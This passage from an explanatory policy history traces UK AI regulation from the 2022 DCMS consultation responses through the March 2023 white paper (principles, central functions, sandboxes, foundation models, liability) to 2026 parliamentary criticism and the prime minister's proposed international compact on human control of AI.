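ICAEW objected to using autonomy to decide which systems were in scope. Some AI tools make a prediction or suggestion and leave the decision to a person. ICAEW's example was software that flags transactions as possible money laundering for an employee to review, so it does not act autonomously. But if the software misses a transaction, the employee may never look at it, and if it wrongly flags one, the employee may trust the software over their own judgement (automation bias).

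ICAEW conceded that the tool might be in scope if a prediction counted as a decision, a question DCMS had not settled. The bank would have to obey money-laundering law either way, but a regulator that followed the autonomy test literally might not apply the AI principles to the tool. Article 22 similarly does not cover decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. ICAEW also noted, as Osborne Clarke had, that investment law already defined AI. That definition includes technology that makes recommendations and predictions.

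techUK worried about the opposite mistake. It said businesses must be able to tell whether their product counts as AI, and that too broad a definition would take in calculators, calendar software and ticket scanners. It wanted a definition close to established international ones.

The government decided against a single definition. It acknowledged that one would give businesses more certainty, but thought regulators could respond faster to new technology if they refined definitions for their own fields. It also said that respondents largely considered the two characteristics fit for purpose, and that most of the concern was about keeping regulators' definitions consistent. Consistency would not resolve ICAEW's objection, because regulators could all apply the autonomy test in the same way and still miss the same advisory tools.

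### Which risks should count?

DCMS had told regulators to concentrate on real risks rather than hypothetical ones. ICAEW feared that if regulators had to wait for evidence, they would deal only with harms that had already happened. BCS supported the focus on real risks, provided that regulators could be more cautious with new applications not yet tried outside the laboratory.

The CMA agreed with the general approach but asked for more attention to harms that build up slowly or spread across many people. If a few companies control the chips, data and computing power needed for AI, competition may weaken over years without a single incident a regulator could point to. Customers would pay higher prices for worse products, and competitors might go out of business.

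Industry respondents mostly wanted clarity about which AI risks were acceptable. The AI company Faculty agreed with techUK that assessments of AI risk can be ambiguous, and thought it risky to leave the judgement to individuals and companies. It also wanted regulators to employ data scientists and engineers. According to the government, several respondents asked for a central description of "unacceptable risk". The government declined to set up a single risk framework for the same reason it had declined a single definition of AI, but agreed to monitor risks centrally.

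### Foundation models and liability

DCMS wanted regulators to judge AI by how people use it. This is difficult for a foundation model, which a company trains on very large amounts of data and others can adapt to many tasks. The company may not know how others will use the model, and each regulator may see only the uses in its own sector.

Jess Whittlestone led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. In *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, she accepted that context-based regulation had many advantages, but thought that keeping up with AI progress would be one of its biggest challenges. She asked for the white paper to address this problem, and recommended that a central government body monitor progress in AI and the resources going into it.

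Whittlestone also warned that some harms would not fit within any existing regulator's remit, such as those from AI for dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good. She suggested that several bodies might share the work if each had a clear mandate and enough capacity, and did not think a single new regulator was necessarily the answer.

Foundation models also make it harder to decide who should pay when something goes wrong. BCS pointed out that most digital products combine components from suppliers in different countries, who constantly update or replace them. A business may therefore struggle to guarantee that its own product will keep working as intended.

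Some respondents said that the paper took no position on liability, and that a clear allocation would help enforcement and attract investment. Some wanted rules aimed at foundation models where appropriate, because large companies often build these models and the rules would therefore reduce the legal burden on small companies. The government declined to allocate liability centrally, reasoning that AI supply chains involve many different actors and that regulators were best placed to begin allocating responsibility in their own sectors. This left companies that build foundation models without an obvious regulator, and guidance alone could not shift liability to them.

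### Why firms might follow stricter foreign rules

A company that sells the same AI product in several countries may find it cheaper to build one version that meets the strictest rules than to maintain a separate one for each market. ICAEW expected many firms to do this. It said that even the smallest AI businesses usually sell abroad, and that multinationals already tend to adopt the most demanding rules by default. If the EU's AI Act became the standard, as the GDPR had for data protection, a British exporter would have to comply with it however light the UK rules were, and so would gain little from the UK's approach. A competitor that sold only in Britain could avoid the cost of complying with the EU rules.

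ICAEW accepted that light regulation would help firms that operate only in the UK, but expected these to be a small share of AI businesses, though it gave no figures. Open Rights Group warned that a British firm could invest in a system that is legal at home and then discover that it cannot sell it abroad. BCS wanted as little divergence from the EU as possible, and the ICO also asked the government to limit friction with other countries' rules. The CMA was more optimistic about the UK's influence on other countries, and encouraged the government to promote context-specific regulation internationally.

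Respondents also supported an international agreement under which Britain would accept AI systems that other major markets had authorised. As the government described it, this would make importing AI easier but would not by itself open foreign markets to British firms. The government did not commit to such an agreement, but promised to work on compatible rules through the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe.

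### What was missing from the principles

Most published responses supported the idea of common principles, but many suggested additions. ICAEW wanted explicit references to privacy and human wellbeing. BCS wanted developers to prepare for exceptional conditions they could reasonably foresee, because the security principle covered only normal use. It also wanted organisations to record an AI system's outputs where necessary, so that they could investigate complaints about bias, but recognised that the records might create a new data protection problem. In *Our consultation response to DCMS's policy paper*, Livingstone, Pothong and Atabey (2022) argued for an approach based on children's rights.

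Open Rights Group and the CMA criticised the transparency principle for different reasons. Open Rights Group rejected DCMS's claim that nobody can always explain an AI system's decisions. It said that computers are deterministic and that an explanation is always possible, although it may be difficult or expensive. This is doubtful, since an engineer can trace every calculation in a large model without finding a reason that the person affected would understand. But the group also usefully asked who bears the consequences when a company decides that an explanation costs too much. The CMA warned that too much transparency could do harm. If companies reveal how their pricing software works, competitors can learn from it too, which may make it easier for them to keep prices high together. The CMA thought a regulator might inspect the system privately in such cases.

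Open Rights Group also objected to how DCMS had adapted the OECD's principles. The OECD links fairness to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and includes privacy, equality and labour rights. DCMS had asked mainly that important decisions be justifiable and not arbitrary. The group called this cherry-picking, because the OECD had said its principles should be taken as a whole.

Other respondents asked the government to mention human rights, and a small number wanted it to add environmental sustainability, either as a principle or through impact assessments. The government named neither in its revised principles because it expected regulators to follow existing law when applying them. That is reasonable for regulators' own conduct, since the Human Rights Act 1998 already binds them as public authorities. But the Act does not directly bind most private companies, and the government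 did not identify any existing law that would address AI's environmental effects.

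## What did the March 2023 white paper keep and change?

DCMS had planned to publish the white paper in late 2022, but it came out on 29 March 2023 and contains no explanation for the delay. By then, Michelle Donelan had replaced Nadine Dorries as the minister in charge of DCMS. She took over in September 2022, when Liz Truss became prime minister, and stayed on when Rishi Sunak succeeded Truss the following month. In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put Donelan in charge and gave it responsibility for AI policy.

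### The Vallance review

At the Autumn Statement in November 2022, the government asked Sir Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, to lead a review of technology regulation separate from the white paper, according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023), an article for technology lawyers. In a letter to the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), he described the task as finding regulation that would attract investment and help British businesses grow. His report on digital technologies, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), followed in March 2023. Its main recommendations covered sandboxes, generative AI, data and transport.

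A regulatory sandbox lets companies develop or test new products with a regulator's help, sometimes under relaxed rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2023) reported that Vallance wanted several regulators to have a joint AI sandbox running within six months, and that in the March Budget Hunt accepted all the recommendations. HM Government (2023) put the sandbox first in its published response.

The white paper drew on Vallance for two different arguments. The first was that the government needed to act quickly, because there was little time to make the UK a leading place to build foundational AI companies. The second was that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. The second argument supported the decision not to legislate, but DCMS had already taken that position four months before Vallance's review began. Hunt had also asked Vallance how regulation could encourage growth, so the review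 was not an independent test of whether light regulation protects people.

### What stayed the same

The government kept the two characteristics it used to identify AI, though it renamed adaptiveness "adaptivity". Regulators would still write their own detailed definitions, but the government now promised to monitor those definitions and help regulators align any that diverged.

The white paper also kept the plan to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It gave the example of a system that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, which carries little risk even in critical infrastructure. Regulators had told the government that risk assessments should also count what is lost by not using AI, for instance in heavy industry or healthcare. The white paper contains no method for weighing a benefit to one group against a harm to another.

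The white paper kept existing regulators in charge. The government argued that a new AI regulator would cause "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing ones. It was also more cautious about changing regulators' powers and remits, which DCMS had been willing to consider in 2022. It did not expect to extend any remit at the time, and warned in a footnote that a regulator trying to enforce a principle beyond its powers might face a legal challenge. In another footnote, it accepted that AI systems could write wills or contracts without oversight from any legal regulator. Where a gap like this created a serious risk, regulators would have to work with the government on a remedy, which might still mean a wider remit or new legislation.

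### What changed, and who asked for it

| Subject | July 2022 | March 2023 | Origin of the change, according to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six | Five, with safety and security merged | Call for views, research on public attitudes, and its own view that safety and security overlapped |
| Responsibility | An identifiable person or company must be liable | "Accountability and governance" across the AI life cycle | Call for views for the fuller treatment of governance; no source for dropping the demand on liability |
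| Coordination | Cooperation between regulators, with light support | Seven central functions, at first inside government | Call for views, and its own finding that regulators were unevenly prepared |
| Legal duty | None planned | A duty to have due regard, expected later | Call for views |
| Sandboxes | No section of their own | A pilot with several regulators | Vallance, and interest in the call for views |
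| Foundation models | No section of their own | A separate section, but no new rules | No single source; it cited rapid technical progress |

### The five principles

The revised principles were less like instructions than those of 2022, but the UK government defined them more fully:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, and organisations should keep assessing and managing the risks.
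- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People directly affected by an AI system should be able to get enough information to enforce their rights, perhaps through product labels. The government dropped DCMS's suggestion that regulators might ban unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Regulators would still define fairness for their own fields, but the government expected them to consider equality, human rights, data protection, consumer and competition law. It wanted them to write joint guidance where their fields overlapped.
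- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use effectively, with clear lines of accountability.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people and companies should be able to contest an AI outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. The government expected regulators to encourage informal ways of complaining too, but created no new rights.

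The white paper merged the safety and security principles, which made little practical difference because regulators still had to consider both. Its new definition of fairness mattered more because it tied fairness to laws that regulators and courts could already enforce.

The government also drew on research by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation into what the public expected of AI governance. Participants wanted transparency, fairness and accountability, all of which became principles. They also raised privacy, which the government left to data protection law.

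### Accountability without a liable person

Under the 2022 wording, someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system should have been able to identify a person or company that was liable. In the March 2023 white paper, the UK government described accountability as expecting organisations to take appropriate measures to keep their AI systems working properly. The lender and the company that built the model might each document key decisions, assess the system's impact or allow an audit. Existing law would still determine which of them, if either, had to compensate the customer.

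The government thought it was "too soon" to decide who should be liable. Too much liability for businesses that use AI might lead them to avoid it, and too much for companies that build foundation models might reduce innovation, since those companies cannot control everything others do with the models. The government planned to consult lawyers and technical experts, and said it would consider intervening if existing law divided responsibility unfairly or ineffectively.

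This was more realistic than the 2022 principle, which guidance alone could not have delivered. But the government dropped the clearest commitment among the original six principles and did not say what evidence would persuade it to act.

### The central functions

DCMS had proposed what the UK government later called "a small coordination layer". The white paper replaced this with seven functions:

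- monitoring and evaluating the framework as a whole
- helping regulators apply the principles consistently
- assessing AI risks across the economy
- supporting innovators, including through sandboxes
- informing businesses and the public
- looking out for new developments in AI
- keeping British rules compatible with those of other countries

These functions would have worked mainly through information and advice. For example, if AI tools began to produce invalid wills, officials could record the risk in a central register, find that no legal regulator covered it and suggest to ministers a change in a regulator's remit. If two regulators gave companies conflicting advice, officials could bring them together to resolve it. But the government did not propose to let officials give regulators orders, because it wanted to preserve the regulators' independence.

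DCMS had emphasised real, identifiable risks. In the white paper, the government said its central risk function would also monitor unlikely but very serious risks, including threats to human survival from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). Individual regulators could still concentrate on everyday harms in their own fields.

The case for more central support rested partly on the government's own research, which found that many regulators lacked technical expertise, knowledge of how companies were using AI, or experience of working with other regulators. The government asked for views on a shared team of AI experts that several regulators could use, which was similar to the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for a shared hub.

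The government ruled out giving all this work to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which was not designed for such a broad role. Officials would do the work at first, so the government would be judging the success of its own framework, though an independent body might take over later.

The timetable was also slow. The government planned to issue the principles and initial guidance to regulators within six months, but expected to have a first version of all the central functions, a draft risk register and an evaluation of the framework only after a year or more. Regulators would therefore have to start applying the principles before all the promised support was in place.

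### The duty to have due regard

The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles after an initial period without one. A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but could still decide that its field needed no action. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis even to consider the principles, and the duty would have given them one.

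The duty would have done less for regulators that lacked enforcement powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), for example, would have had to consider fairness in AI but still could not have issued fines. The duty also would not have brought AI-written wills within a legal regulator's remit.

The government would introduce the duty only "when parliamentary time allows", and not at all if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. It would also consider exemptions, such as for regulators working on national security.

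### Sandboxes and foundation models

According to the UK government, the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster on average. For AI, the government planned a sandbox pilot in which several regulators would advise companies in a single industry. It preferred to start with tailored advice rather than real or simulated trials, and would expand the scheme to more industries later.

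A single-industry pilot could at first have helped a company like the start-up in the 2022 paper with only one of its three markets. Vallance had also recommended that a sandbox be operating within six months, but in the white paper the government promised only plans for a pilot in that time.

The government acknowledged that foundation models exposed a weakness in regulating AI by its use. It wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit. A defect in one model could also quickly spread to every product that other companies had built on it. But the government considered specific regulation "premature", and chose to monitor the models and consult on how to govern them. It had also announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British expertise.

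One idea in the consultation was to measure compute, the computing power used to train a model. The UK government thought compute was much easier to assess than data or talent, and suggested that the law might require companies to report models above a certain size. It noted that this would become less useful if more AI development was open-source, and cited evidence from Whittlestone's think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Such a rule would have applied to developers whatever their customers did with the models, departing from the principle of regulating only uses.

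### Too little responsibility for developers

The white paper's treatment of liability and foundation models remained controversial. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the system that developed from these choices. The committee of MPs and peers had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concluded that powerful technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee also found that no single body was coordinating AI regulation, which left some people without redress.

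In 2023 the UK government wrote that legal responsibility should go to whoever was best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risks, which is close to the committee's view. The government and the committee disagreed about whether Parliament had to act to achieve this. The committee wanted a new AI law and regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong penalties.

The government argued in the white paper that early rules could hold back innovation and that a new regulator would get in the way of existing ones. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it again emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators when it replied to the committee on 20 November 2026.

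The argument about timing was reasonable in March 2023, when the government had little experience of foundation models and promised to gather evidence. It was much weaker by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed liability among the gaps in British AI regulation. *Guardrails for growth* also listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to inspect models and stop dangerous activity.

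The objection to a new regulator is harder to dismiss. Existing regulators would still need to deal with AI in medicine or finance, and Parliament would have to decide which was in charge when their work overlapped with the new body's. The human rights committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) that no country yet had a fit-for-purpose approach to AI regulation. Ministers therefore had no proven model to copy, but they could have made developers more responsible without creating a new regulator.

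### After the white paper

The government responded to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. It kept the principles non-statutory and did not introduce the duty to have due regard to them, but said it would keep the question under review. It also expected developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to need binding rules eventually.

Labour won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, it still relied mainly on the approach it had inherited. In a written answer on 28 September 2026, a Foreign Office minister said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five days earlier, the AI minister had written that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions"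 (Narayan, 2026).

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain would pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

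Business Quarter reported that when MPs asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government had not set a timetable for the bill that the human rights committee had called for in September.
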